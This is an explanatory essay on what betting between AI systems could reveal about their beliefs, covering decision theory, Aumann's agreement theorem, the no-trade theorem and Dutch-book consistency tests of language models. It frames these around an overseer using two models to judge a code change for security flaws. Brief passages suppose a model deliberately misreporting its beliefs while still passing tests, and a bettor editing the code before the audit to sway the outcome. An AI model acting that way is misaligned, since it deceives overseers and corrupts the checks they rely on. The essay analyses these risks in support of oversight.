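# What betting between AI systems would reveal about their beliefs and priors

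## Beliefs, priors and betting odds

Betting between AI systems is one way to try to find out what they believe. Someone asks two systems about the same claim, lets each stake something on the answer it favours, and infers their probabilities from the odds they accept or refuse. The idea comes partly from philosophy, which has long used bets to measure belief, and partly from economics, which has theorems about when rational people should bet with each other.

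Suppose an overseer has to decide today whether to accept a programmer's change to a piece of software, and the change is too long and intricate for the overseer to check. The overseer gives it to two AI systems, A and B, and asks each for the probability of X, the claim that the change contains a security flaw. A answers 0.8 and B answers 0.2. An audit will settle the matter in a few months. A may have found something in the code, or it may raise the alarm about most changes, and it faces no penalty for answering 0.8 in either case. Would making the two systems bet show what they really think?

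### A belief as a price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later the statistician Bruno de Finetti tied belief to betting. On their account, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*).

If A's probability for X is 0.8, the ticket is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 to A on average. At a price of 0.7, A expects to gain 0.1 by buying. At 0.9 it expects to gain 0.1 by selling, and at 0.8 it has no reason to do either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, compares finding this price to weighing an object on a balance, with the tester adjusting the price until A prefers neither buying nor selling. One price is enough to measure A's probabilities for both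 X and not-X, because selling a ticket on X for 0.8 has the same effect as buying a ticket on not-X for 0.2.

The same belief can also be expressed as odds or log-odds. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of X, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. A bettor with this belief can risk 4 to win 1 on X and expect to break even. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.8, 0 for 0.5, and about −1.39 for 0.2.

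This does not work as a strict definition of belief, and the textbook calls it indefensible. Most people value a second million less than the first, so what they will pay depends on their wealth as well as their beliefs. Sometimes the bet also changes the facts. Someone confident that they will buy no bets today should not pay 0.95 for a ticket on that claim, because buying it would make the claim false. The encyclopedia adds that some people refuse to bet at any price, or ask more for a ticket than they would pay for it, so no single price measures their belief.

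The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* raises a further objection that is important for software audits. The price of a ticket measures the chance that the claim is true and that somebody pays out. If A is 90 percent sure of a flaw but thinks the audit has only a two-in-three chance of finding it, A should pay no more than 0.6 for the ticket. An overseer who takes that price as A's probability of a flaw will underestimate the probability by at least 0.3.

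Ramsey knew the betting method had limits but thought it fundamentally sound. That seems about right if one treats a price as an imperfect measurement of a belief rather than a definition of it.

### The example in numbers

A reached its probability of 0.8 by updating on evidence. A system's prior is the probability it holds before seeing a given piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it holds afterwards. Suppose A and B both start with a prior of 0.5 for X. (Real changes contain security flaws much less often, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each system then runs its own analysis of the code, which returns either "flaw" or "clean". Neither sees the other's result, so each result is a private signal. Each signal is right 80 percent of the time. The signals are also independent given the truth, which means that among flawed changes, and likewise among clean ones, a mistake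 by A doesn't change the probability of a mistake by B.

Suppose A's result is "flaw", which occurs for 80 percent of flawed changes and 20 percent of clean ones. The ratio of these two rates, 4, is the result's likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A's prior odds are 1 to 1, so its posterior odds are 4 to 1 and its posterior is 0.8. B's result is "clean", which has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and B's posterior is 0.2.

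On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition. A moves from 0 to 1.39 and B from 0 to −1.39. A third reviewer with the same prior who saw both results would add the two changes, get 0, and return to a probability of 0.5. If both results had been "flaw", the sum would have been 2.77, a probability of about 0.94.

But the same pair of numbers can arise without any private signals. A might start at 0.8 because it expects flaws in most changes of this kind, and B at 0.2 because it does not. Both might then find nothing in the code that changes their estimates. The overseer sees the same numbers in both cases but needs to respond differently. If the systems have seen different evidence, the overseer should get them to share it, but if they only have different starting points, there is no evidence to share and the overseer has to work out which starting point suits this software better.

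Bettors have a common prior if they all start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen, as A and B do in the first version of the example. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the overseer privately tells each system the other's number, both know both numbers, but A doesn't know whether B knows A's number. If the overseer announces the numbers to both systems together, and each is aware that the other is listening, the numbers become common knowledge.

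### What counts as a language model's belief

In practice A and B would be language models, programs that produce text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Several things could be called such a model's belief about X. One is the number the model writes when the overseer asks for a probability. Another is the probability it gives to "yes" as its next token when the overseer asks "Does the change contain a security flaw?" A third is the price at which it stops buying tickets on X when the overseer offers them.

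Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss the first two and a variant in which the researcher asks the same question a hundred times and counts the answers. They think language models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but see a real possibility that none of these techniques tracks that confidence.

The measures give different results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to four models and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the confidence a model stated and the probability it gave to its answer token. Each measure independently helped predict when a model would decline to answer if it had that option, so it would be a mistake to treat one as the real belief and the other as noise. In Gemma 3 27B, the only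 model whose internal activity they examined for this, the activity just before the answer carried the information in both measures, which suggests that each captures only part of a richer internal state. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar gap between a model's stated probabilities of choosing an option and those implied by its actual choices.

Bets are a third measure of a model's beliefs, and in older models they could contradict its stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. At most 79 percent of any model's bets were on the side its own stated confidence favoured, and the GPT-4o models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Nearly all of the models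 had bet sensibly on a fair coin in a warm-up, so they understood the task. Learning from the market's probability doesn't explain much of this either, because it could reasonably shrink a bet to nothing but should not reverse it.

Newer models look considerably better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 responses to each of 500 cases, which involved screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, or predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and some for a decision. Others offered a bet, such as one that gains 4 points if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false, which is worth taking at any probability above 0.2. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict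 all the responses. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of its predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the act as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion and need not be a mistake. The effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

The gap that Pal and colleagues found has therefore probably narrowed a lot. The two experiments differ somewhat, though, because Pal and colleagues showed their models a price that other forecasters had produced, whereas the bets in Smolin and Wilder's prompts had fixed payoffs and no opponent. A bet between A and B is closer to Pal and colleagues' experiment.

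There is some evidence that actions carry information that statements leave out, and this is the main reason to hope that betting would be informative. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, decide on a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, the decision should not help an observer predict who was ill. It did help modestly. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut prediction error by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 percent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. They warn that a sophisticated enough model could misreport on purpose and still pass their tests.

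### What its prior could be

A language model's "prior" is most usefully defined as the dispositions it has from training before it reads the case at hand. A's prior for X would show in the probability A gives if the overseer describes the kind of program and change but withholds the code.

Two copies of one model share a prior in this sense, but they can reach different probabilities after reading the same code. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. One can treat this variation as noise, or treat the reasoning as a private signal, since one copy has worked through an argument that the other has not. Either way, a disagreement between two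 copies is poor evidence that their priors differ.

A system's prior can be calculated from its posterior only if the system updates correctly. On the log-odds scale, a Bayesian's prior is the posterior minus the weight of the evidence, so if A is Bayesian and ends at 1.39 after a signal worth 1.39, it must have started at 0. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models do not update accurately when they answer without reasoning first. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which asks whether a model's predictions can be read as coherent updating from a hidden prior, cites earlier experiments in which models broke a condition that such updating has to meet. An overseer who wants to know the prior of a model like that should ask for it before showing the model the code.

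### What a trade could mean

Suppose A now buys a ticket on X from B for 0.5. The obvious explanation is that they have different evidence, A having seen a "flaw" and B a "clean". At that price, each would seem to expect a gain of 0.3.

This is the one explanation that theory rules out for rational systems with a common prior. If B's result had been "flaw", B would value the ticket at 0.8 and would not sell it for 0.5. So A can infer from B's willingness to sell that B's result was "clean". Once A takes that into account, its probability falls to 0.5 and it no longer expects to gain. B can reason the same way about A's willingness to buy. At any price other than 0.5, one of them would now expect to lose, and at 0.5 neither expects a gain to offset the risk. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general version of this, the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*.

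If a trade happens anyway, it must have another cause, such as different priors. If A started at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and both know this, then A learns nothing new about the code from B's offer to sell, and both can still expect to gain.

One side may be hedging, which means buying protection against a loss elsewhere. The textbook's example is a person with £10,000 who faces a 5 percent chance of losing £9,000 and pays £1,000 for full insurance. Treated as a bet, that price implies a probability of about 11 percent, more than twice what the person believes. A system that expects a penalty if a flaw comes to light has a similar reason to overpay for a ticket on X.

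The trade may also be an error. A may bet against its own estimate, as Pal and colleagues' models did, or fail to take into account why B is willing to sell.

Or one side may be exploiting the other. If B sells tickets on X for 0.5 and tickets on not-X for 0.4, A can buy one of each for 0.9 and collect 1 whatever the audit finds (a Dutch book). A would then hold a ticket on X without any opinion about the code.

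## Why two rational systems with the same prior should refuse to bet

The no-trade theorem grew out of an earlier result about disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Aumann hesitated to publish this because the proof takes only a few lines once you have the right definitions.

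### The agreement theorem

The definitions start from a list of possible states of the world. For A and B, a state specifies whether the change contains a flaw, what A's analysis returned and what B's analysis returned. That gives eight states, and the common prior assigns a probability to each. A's evidence sorts the states into groups, called cells. A knows which cell the true state is in but cannot tell the states within it apart. One of A's cells holds the four states in which A's analysis returned "flaw". These four have a total prior probability of 0.5, and the two with a real flaw have a total of 0.4, so A's posterior probability of a flaw in that cell is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

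An event is common knowledge between A and B if it contains a set of states, C, that includes the true state and consists of whole cells for A and also of whole cells for B. Neither system then considers any state outside C possible, neither thinks the other might, and so on through every level.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- A and B have the same prior.
- Each updates by Bayes' rule and always knows which of its own cells it is in.
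- Every combination of evidence they might receive has a positive prior probability.
- Each knows how the other's evidence sorts the states, though not which cell the other is in. (Aumann considers this harmless, because a full description of a state can include how each person gets their information.)
- Their posteriors are common knowledge.

Two systems with the same prior can disagree even when each knows the other's posterior. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. Suppose A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But B thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 A would not know whether B's number was 1/3 or 1. So B doesn't know that A knows B's number, and the disagreement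 can last. If both announce their numbers openly, the disagreement soon ends. B's 1/3 rules out state 4. In state 3, A would then know that the claim was false, so when A repeats 1/2, B can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

If common knowledge is slightly imperfect, the agents' posteriors can differ only slightly. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a generalisation by Monderer, Samet and Neeman in which the agents are confident of the posteriors to degree p, confident to degree p that the others are, and so on. With a common prior, their posteriors can then differ by at most 1 − p. At p = 0.95, A's and B's posteriors could differ by at most 0.05.

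The positive-probability assumption is easy to overlook, but it matters because a prior gives no guidance about what to believe after an event that had probability zero. In an example from Yang and Brandenburger's *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026), two agents start out certain of the same state. If that state turns out to be false, one becomes certain of a second state and the other of a third. Each can then be certain that they disagree, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Something similar could happen to two code reviewers who meet a kind of attack that neither had thought possible. Yang and Brandenburger also show that the theorem does not need a full common prior. The agents only need to hold the same probabilities whenever they have the same information, provided that each is certain of its own beliefs and treats anything it is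 certain of as part of its information.

### Why both sides cannot expect to gain

A bet adds to a disagreement the condition that B loses whatever A wins. If A's gain in each state is f, B's gain is −f. For example, if A buys a ticket on X from B for 0.5, f is 0.5 in every state with a flaw and −0.5 in every state without one.

Suppose it is common knowledge that both systems expect to gain. Then A must expect to gain in every one of its cells within C, because if there were a cell in C where it did not, the fact would not be common knowledge. Multiply A's expected gain in each of these cells by the cell's prior probability and add up the results. The total is positive, and it equals

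Σ p(state) × f(state), summed over all the states in C.

B's cells also fill C exactly, so the same calculation for B gives

−Σ p(state) × f(state), summed over the same states,

and this must be positive too. But a number and its negative cannot both be positive, so there is no such bet. If the systems had different priors, the two sums would use different values of p and could both be positive.

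*Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) points out that Aumann's theorem follows from this argument. If posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 were common knowledge, both sides would expect to gain from trading a ticket priced at 0.5, and both would know it.

### The bet between A and B

In the original example, where A's result is "flaw" and B's is "clean", A seems to gain 0.3 by buying a ticket on X for 0.5. That gain is an average over B's two possible results.

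| B's result | Its probability, given A's "flaw" | Probability of X given both results | A's expected gain at 0.5 | Would B sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flaw" | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.44 | No |
| "clean" | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

Multiplying 0.68 by 0.44 gives about 0.3, so all of A's expected gain comes from the case where B refuses to sell. Economists call this adverse selection. The people willing to take the other side of a bet are disproportionately those with a good reason to. B faces the same problem, so a small fee or a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop the trade.

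Sometimes only one system may back out. If A's analysis is right 90 percent of the time and B's is still right 80 percent of the time, the two results together give odds of a flaw of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of about 0.69. At a price of 0.5, A would still like to buy after working out that B's result was "clean". B refuses because it can work out that A's result was "flaw" and that the ticket is worth more than the price. An overseer who saw only B's refusal might wrongly infer that B agreed with A from the start.

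Sometimes the systems need to reason further. Milgrom and Stokey give an example that adapts easily to the audit. Suppose every change is one of five types, and neither system can always tell which. The table gives the prior probability of each combination.

| Type | With a flaw | Without a flaw | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
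| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Someone proposes a bet at even odds, with A betting on a flaw and B against. The true type is 3. A knows only that it is 3 or 4, so A puts the probability of a flaw at 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, and puts the probability of no flaw at 2/3. If neither thinks about the other, both accept.

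A still bets after one step of strategic reasoning. It considers what B would do if the type were 4 and finds that B would accept then too, since B would assign a probability of 5/9 to there being no flaw. A therefore concludes that it can learn nothing from B's acceptance.

Milgrom and Stokey show that fuller reasoning stops the bet. If the type were 1, B would know it and refuse, because a flaw would be 80 percent likely. So if A knew only that the type was 1 or 2, it would take B's acceptance to mean type 2, where a flaw is 25 percent likely, and would refuse. In the same way, A would refuse in type 5, so B would refuse if it knew only that the type was 4 or 5. A actually knows that the type is 3 or 4, so it can conclude that B will accept only in type 3, where a flaw is exactly as likely as not and neither side can expect to gain.

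A and B could also come to refuse the bet by discussing it. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who discuss a possible bet and learn from each other's answers. It shows that if they share a prior, and it is common knowledge which states each one's evidence can distinguish, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the five-type example, two rounds are enough. When both say they would accept, each can rule out types 1 and 5. When both say so again, they can rule out types 2 and 4, because in each of those one of them would by now have identified the type and refused. Only type 3 remains, in which the bet is worth nothing to either.

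Agreement does not always come this quickly. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with the view that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses the coin privately. One head in one toss and three heads in four tosses both give a probability of 2/3 that the next toss is heads. Someone who hears "2/3" doesn't know how much evidence is behind it, so the two may have to announce and revise their probabilities several times before they agree.

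### The general no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey proved their theorem for any number of traders, who may exchange goods as well as money. The assumptions are accordingly more general:

- There are finitely many states, and every trader gives each of them a positive prior probability.
- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- The starting position is efficient given the traders' priors. This means that before the new evidence arrives, no trade that depends on the facts in question would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In particular, nobody needs insurance.
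- The traders agree on what the evidence means, in the sense that they assign the same probability to each piece of evidence if X is true, and likewise if X is false.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader finds it at least as good as not trading.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade. The proof is by contradiction. If evidence could create a trade that everyone was known to want, the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever such evidence arrived, so the starting position would not have been efficient.

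These assumptions allow A and B to have different priors for X. Suppose A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and before reading the code they bet until neither wants to bet any more. If they agree on how reliable their analyses are, their private results give them no reason to bet again. The theorem rules out trade caused by new private evidence, but systems with different priors that have never had a chance to bet may still trade.

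The zero-sum proof above covers the simpler case where the bettors care only about their average winnings. In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) credits this version to Geanakoplos and Sebenius. The proof requires a common prior but doesn't have to assume efficiency separately, because moving money between such bettors never raises the sum of their expected winnings.

The theorem also has a version for games in which it is not common knowledge that the other side has accepted, for instance because A and B submit sealed orders that a computer matches. If the systems are in a Nash equilibrium, where each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's, each must expect at least zero from its strategy, because it could secure zero by never trading. Averaged over the common prior, the two expected gains add up to zero, so both must be exactly zero. *Learning and Belief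 Based Trade* describes an equilibrium version for risk-averse traders and notes that Kreps (1977) and Tirole (1982) extended it to some markets with risk-neutral traders. The result therefore still holds when the orders are hidden, but common knowledge of the trade is replaced by the assumption that each system correctly anticipates the other's strategy, which seems a strong assumption for two language models meeting for the first time.

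### The converse

The theorems so far show that a common prior prevents certain bets. The converse is also true when there are finitely many states. If A and B have no common prior, there is some bet that both would accept, even when their acceptance is common knowledge. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, and Yossi Feinberg (2000) each proved a version of this. Morris later noted that a 1990 paper by Nau and McCardle already contained the result implicitly.

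*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a geometric proof. A has one possible posterior for each of its cells, and every weighted average of these posteriors is a prior that A could have started from. The same is true of B. If the two sets of priors share a point, that point is a common prior. If they do not, a flat surface can separate them, and the numbers that define the surface can serve as the payoffs of a bet. All of A's possible posteriors lie on the side where A expects to gain, and all of B's lie on the side where B does.

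For example, suppose A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and each then runs an analysis that is right 70 percent of the time. A ends at 0.90 after "flaw" and 0.63 after "clean". B ends at 0.37 after "flaw" and 0.10 after "clean". Whatever result each system gets, A would buy a ticket at 0.5 and B would sell one, so agreeing to the bet doesn't reveal either system's result.

The converse uses the word "prior" in a slightly unusual sense. Morris points out that a common prior in this sense places no restriction on what a system believed about its own evidence before receiving it. A and B might have disagreed in advance about how often A's analysis would return "flaw", and that disagreement need not lead to a bet once A has its result. The absence of any mutually acceptable bet would show that the posteriors are consistent with some common prior, but not that the two systems started from the same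 one.

An overseer also cannot offer every kind of bet, and the bet that the converse guarantees may depend on what each system has seen as well as on X. Suppose that A and B both start with a probability of 0.5 for X and agree that each analysis is right 80 percent of the time. A thinks their mistakes are independent, so it expects the two results to match 68 percent of the time. B thinks they usually make the same mistakes and expects a match 90 percent of the time. They would trade a ticket that pays 1 if the results match at a price of 0.8. But as long as they keep the results private, no ticket on X has a price at which both expect to gain. Morris proves a related general result, that if bettors can bet only on the fact itself and not on each other's evidence, the absence of trade requires something weaker than a common prior. An audit that settles only bets on X could therefore miss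 a real difference between the two systems' beliefs.

The converse is more delicate when there are infinitely many states, and it has two versions that use different kinds of bet. The strict version uses bets in which every bettor expects a gain in every state. The weak version uses bets in which nobody expects a loss and somebody expects a gain in at least one state. Hellman and Pintér (2025) explain in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* that, with ordinary probabilities, the strict version fails in infinite spaces without further assumptions, such as that the states are countable. They extend the weak version to all infinite spaces, but only by replacing the common prior with a more abstract kind of consistency, which in general no single probability distribution can represent. These complications don't affect a bet on X with a few possible results per system, but they might matter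 if the systems' evidence could vary continuously.

### What a trade shows

Suppose the overseer now sees A buy a ticket on X from B for 0.5, with both sides plainly eager. By the theorem, at least one of its assumptions must be false. The trade doesn't show which one, and there are several candidates:

- A and B may have no common prior. Whether rational agents can differ in this way is an old dispute. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do often disagree. But they may also suspect each other of systematic errors.
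- One of the systems may not reason as a Bayesian. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out which errors in processing information allow agents with a common prior to disagree or speculate. One such error is failing to learn from silence. Suppose A moves from 0.5 to 0.8 when a scanner raises an alarm, but stays at 0.5 when the scanner says nothing, although it should fall to 0.2. If alarms come half the time, A's posterior is 0.65 on average, well above its prior, and the averaging step in the proof no longer works. A system whose prices allow a Dutch book also belongs here.
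- A system may want something other than the bet's expected payoff. It may be hedging, or it may like risk because, for example, only the top scorer in a tournament gets a reward. In a model by Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, fully rational traders with a common prior trade in order to find out how skilled they are.
- The systems may not share an understanding of the game. A may think that B is selling at random, or B may not know that A has analysed the code. They may also stop reasoning too early, as in the five-type example, and *Will AI Trade?* (2025) studies when limits on computation lead to trade.
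- A bettor may be able to influence the outcome. If A can edit the code before the audit, its beliefs about X depend partly on its own plans. Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, show that the link between betting and priors needs extra care in games where players hold beliefs about each other's actions, and their results use only bets that a player cannot manipulate.
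- A third party may be adding money, in which case the gains no longer sum to zero, and subsidised markets use this to get round the theorem.

The price is 0.5 under all four explanations, but they should lead the overseer to very different conclusions about the software. If A saw "flaw", B saw "clean", and both failed to think about the other's motives, combining their evidence gives a 0.5 probability of a flaw. If A's analysis is right 99 percent of the time and B naively relied on its own "clean" result, the probability is about 0.96. If neither found anything and they have different priors, the answer depends on whose prior suits the software better. If A was hedging, its purchase may not be evidence about the code.

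Common knowledge is also hard to verify. If B offers a bet and A accepts before B can withdraw, the trade shows that both were willing when they acted, but not that B would still want the bet after learning that A accepted. Such a trade is therefore weaker evidence against a common prior than one that both systems confirm after learning of each other's acceptance.

### What a refusal shows

Agreement is the most obvious explanation when A and B refuse to bet, but it isn't the only one. In the worked example, their own evidence had led them to 0.8 and 0.2, and each still declined because of what the other's willingness to bet would reveal.

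Caution can prevent a bet even when the systems have different priors. In the simplest case in *No trade under verifiable information* (Galanis, 2025), everybody knows that one trader always knows what the ticket is worth. Nobody else should trade with that trader, whatever their priors. If B wrote the software change and A assumes B knows whether it has a flaw, A should turn down any ticket B wants to sell.

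A system might also refuse a bet because it dislikes risk. Suppose a system has 100 points and values them logarithmically, so that each extra point matters less the more it has. If it thinks a flaw is 55 percent likely, staking 50 points on the flaw at even odds would gain it 5 points on average. It would still refuse, because the possible fall to 50 points outweighs the possible rise to 150.

Trying other prices may not solve the overseer's problem either. Morris's *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* considers two people who have different priors and also private evidence. Each will bet for or against a claim if the odds are good enough, but will refuse to bet either way over a range of odds in between. This result requires evidence that varies smoothly, and it does not hold when there are only a few possible signals. Where it does hold, there is no single price at which a bettor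 switches from buying to selling, and Ramsey and de Finetti wanted to use that price to measure belief.

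## Testing whether a system's stated probabilities are consistent

Before drawing conclusions from a bet between A and B, an overseer should check that each system's probabilities are consistent. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.8 to X, the claim that the change has a flaw, and in a separate conversation gives 0.3 to the claim that it has no flaw. B can then make a Dutch book by selling A a ticket on each claim at those prices, where a ticket pays 1 if its claim is true. B collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whatever the audit finds. But an overseer who saw only the sale of the ticket on X would conclude that B doubts there is a flaw.

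The check requires only the system's answers and the logical relations between the questions, so the overseer can run it months before the audit.

### Measuring inconsistency by a sure profit

Suppose a system states a probability for each claim on a finite list and treats that probability as the price in dollars at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. De Finetti proved in 1937 that some set of these bets makes money from the system in every possible outcome (a Dutch book) if and only if the stated probabilities are inconsistent, meaning that no probability distribution yields all of them. The "only if" part holds because, when a distribution does yield them, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every outcome.

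A system that answers 0.80 and 0.21 for X and not-X fails this test just as a system that answers 0.8 and 0.8 does, so it helps to have a measure of degree. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits mismatched prices without taking a risk, can guarantee per unit of stake. The arbitrageur chooses a stake b for each claim, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the measure is

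max over b, with Σ|b| ≤ 1, of the minimum over all outcomes of Σ b × (y − p).

Against A, the arbitrageur does best by selling half a ticket on each claim. This brings in 0.55 and costs 0.50, for a sure profit of 0.05.

That profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being consistent. The nearest consistent forecast to A's 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.75 and 0.25, which changes each number by 0.05. In general, the sure profit equals the smallest ε for which some consistent forecast lies within ε of every stated probability. It can't be larger because, if we use such a forecast to average the arbitrageur's profit over the outcomes, each ticket gains at most ε on average. The whole set of bets therefore also gains at most ε on average, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets reaches ε, and linear programming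 can find it.

A could protect itself by subtracting this distance, 0.05, from each of its stated probabilities and buying tickets only at the resulting prices. It would then pay 0.75 and 0.25, and B would make no profit. A margin like this may hide an inconsistency from an overseer who looks only at completed trades.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. For the whole range from −1 to 1, it gave 0.8167, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the arbitrageur keeps a third of the 0.0334 price gap, or about 0.011.

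### How inconsistent current models are

Stock returns suit this test because the experimenter can write many questions whose logical relations are certain. Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-days from late 2025 and showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that combine one, two or three of those ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers. The study covered 15 models and 365,100 elicitations.

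The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that, on average, any consistent forecast would have to differ from at least one of the model's 14 answers by about 0.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B's figure was too large for rounding to explain. The model was still more consistent than much newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so consistency doesn't simply follow from general capability.

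More consistent models tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The rank correlation between models' Brier scores and the sure profit available against them was 0.91. Some of this correlation could be an artefact, because several models' training data may include the returns they had to predict. Brier scores also varied far less than sure profits, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

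Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95 percent of its answers were identical across five repeats. Andrews and Sarkar also added short, irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark about having had coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent, and the worst notes raised the sure profit roughly tenfold. In one of the two most harmful notes, the person admitted to being ignorant about forecasting, then gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. The same note came with questions about an event and about its opposite, so a model that moved towards 70 percent both times would give probabilities that sum to more than 100 percent.

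When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. An overseer could use this method to get more consistent probabilities, but a betting opponent can ask one question at a time and choose the wording. Answers from separate sessions are therefore a better guide to how exploitable the system is.

Changing how a question is worded can shift a model's probabilities enough to give a bettor a sure profit. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked small open models about the same claims in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. Buying each bet at the lower of the two prices and selling it at the higher gave an average sure profit of 0.15 per unit of stake against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.06 against one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities.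 Its inconsistencies were mostly in comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, facts it probably did not know.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation that would also apply to larger models. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose also that 60 percent of the supporters and 40 percent of the opponents use one style, and the rest use another. A model that imitates the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked in the first style and 0.4 when asked in the second. Style is evidence of what a writer in the training text will say next, but the style of an overseer's question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A trader can therefore buy a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6. Whether this explains much of the inconsistency in deployed models is an open question, since companies train them further after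 the imitation stage.

### Checks on questions about real events

Before the stock-return study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions from forecasting sites and news articles. It used a language model to generate related questions and applied ten rules. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, paraphrases should get the same answer, and a claim should be no more probable than anything it implies. Under another rule, for conditional probabilities, A's probability for X times its probability that the audit would find a flaw if one exists should equal its probability that a flaw exists and the audit finds it.

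Their main measure is also an arbitrageur's sure profit, but the bets take place in a market where moving the price of a true claim from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p. This makes errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation score about 0.010, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057. Both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.05 for each. The logarithmic version seems better suited to security flaws, which are rare enough that most honest probabilities will be close to 0.

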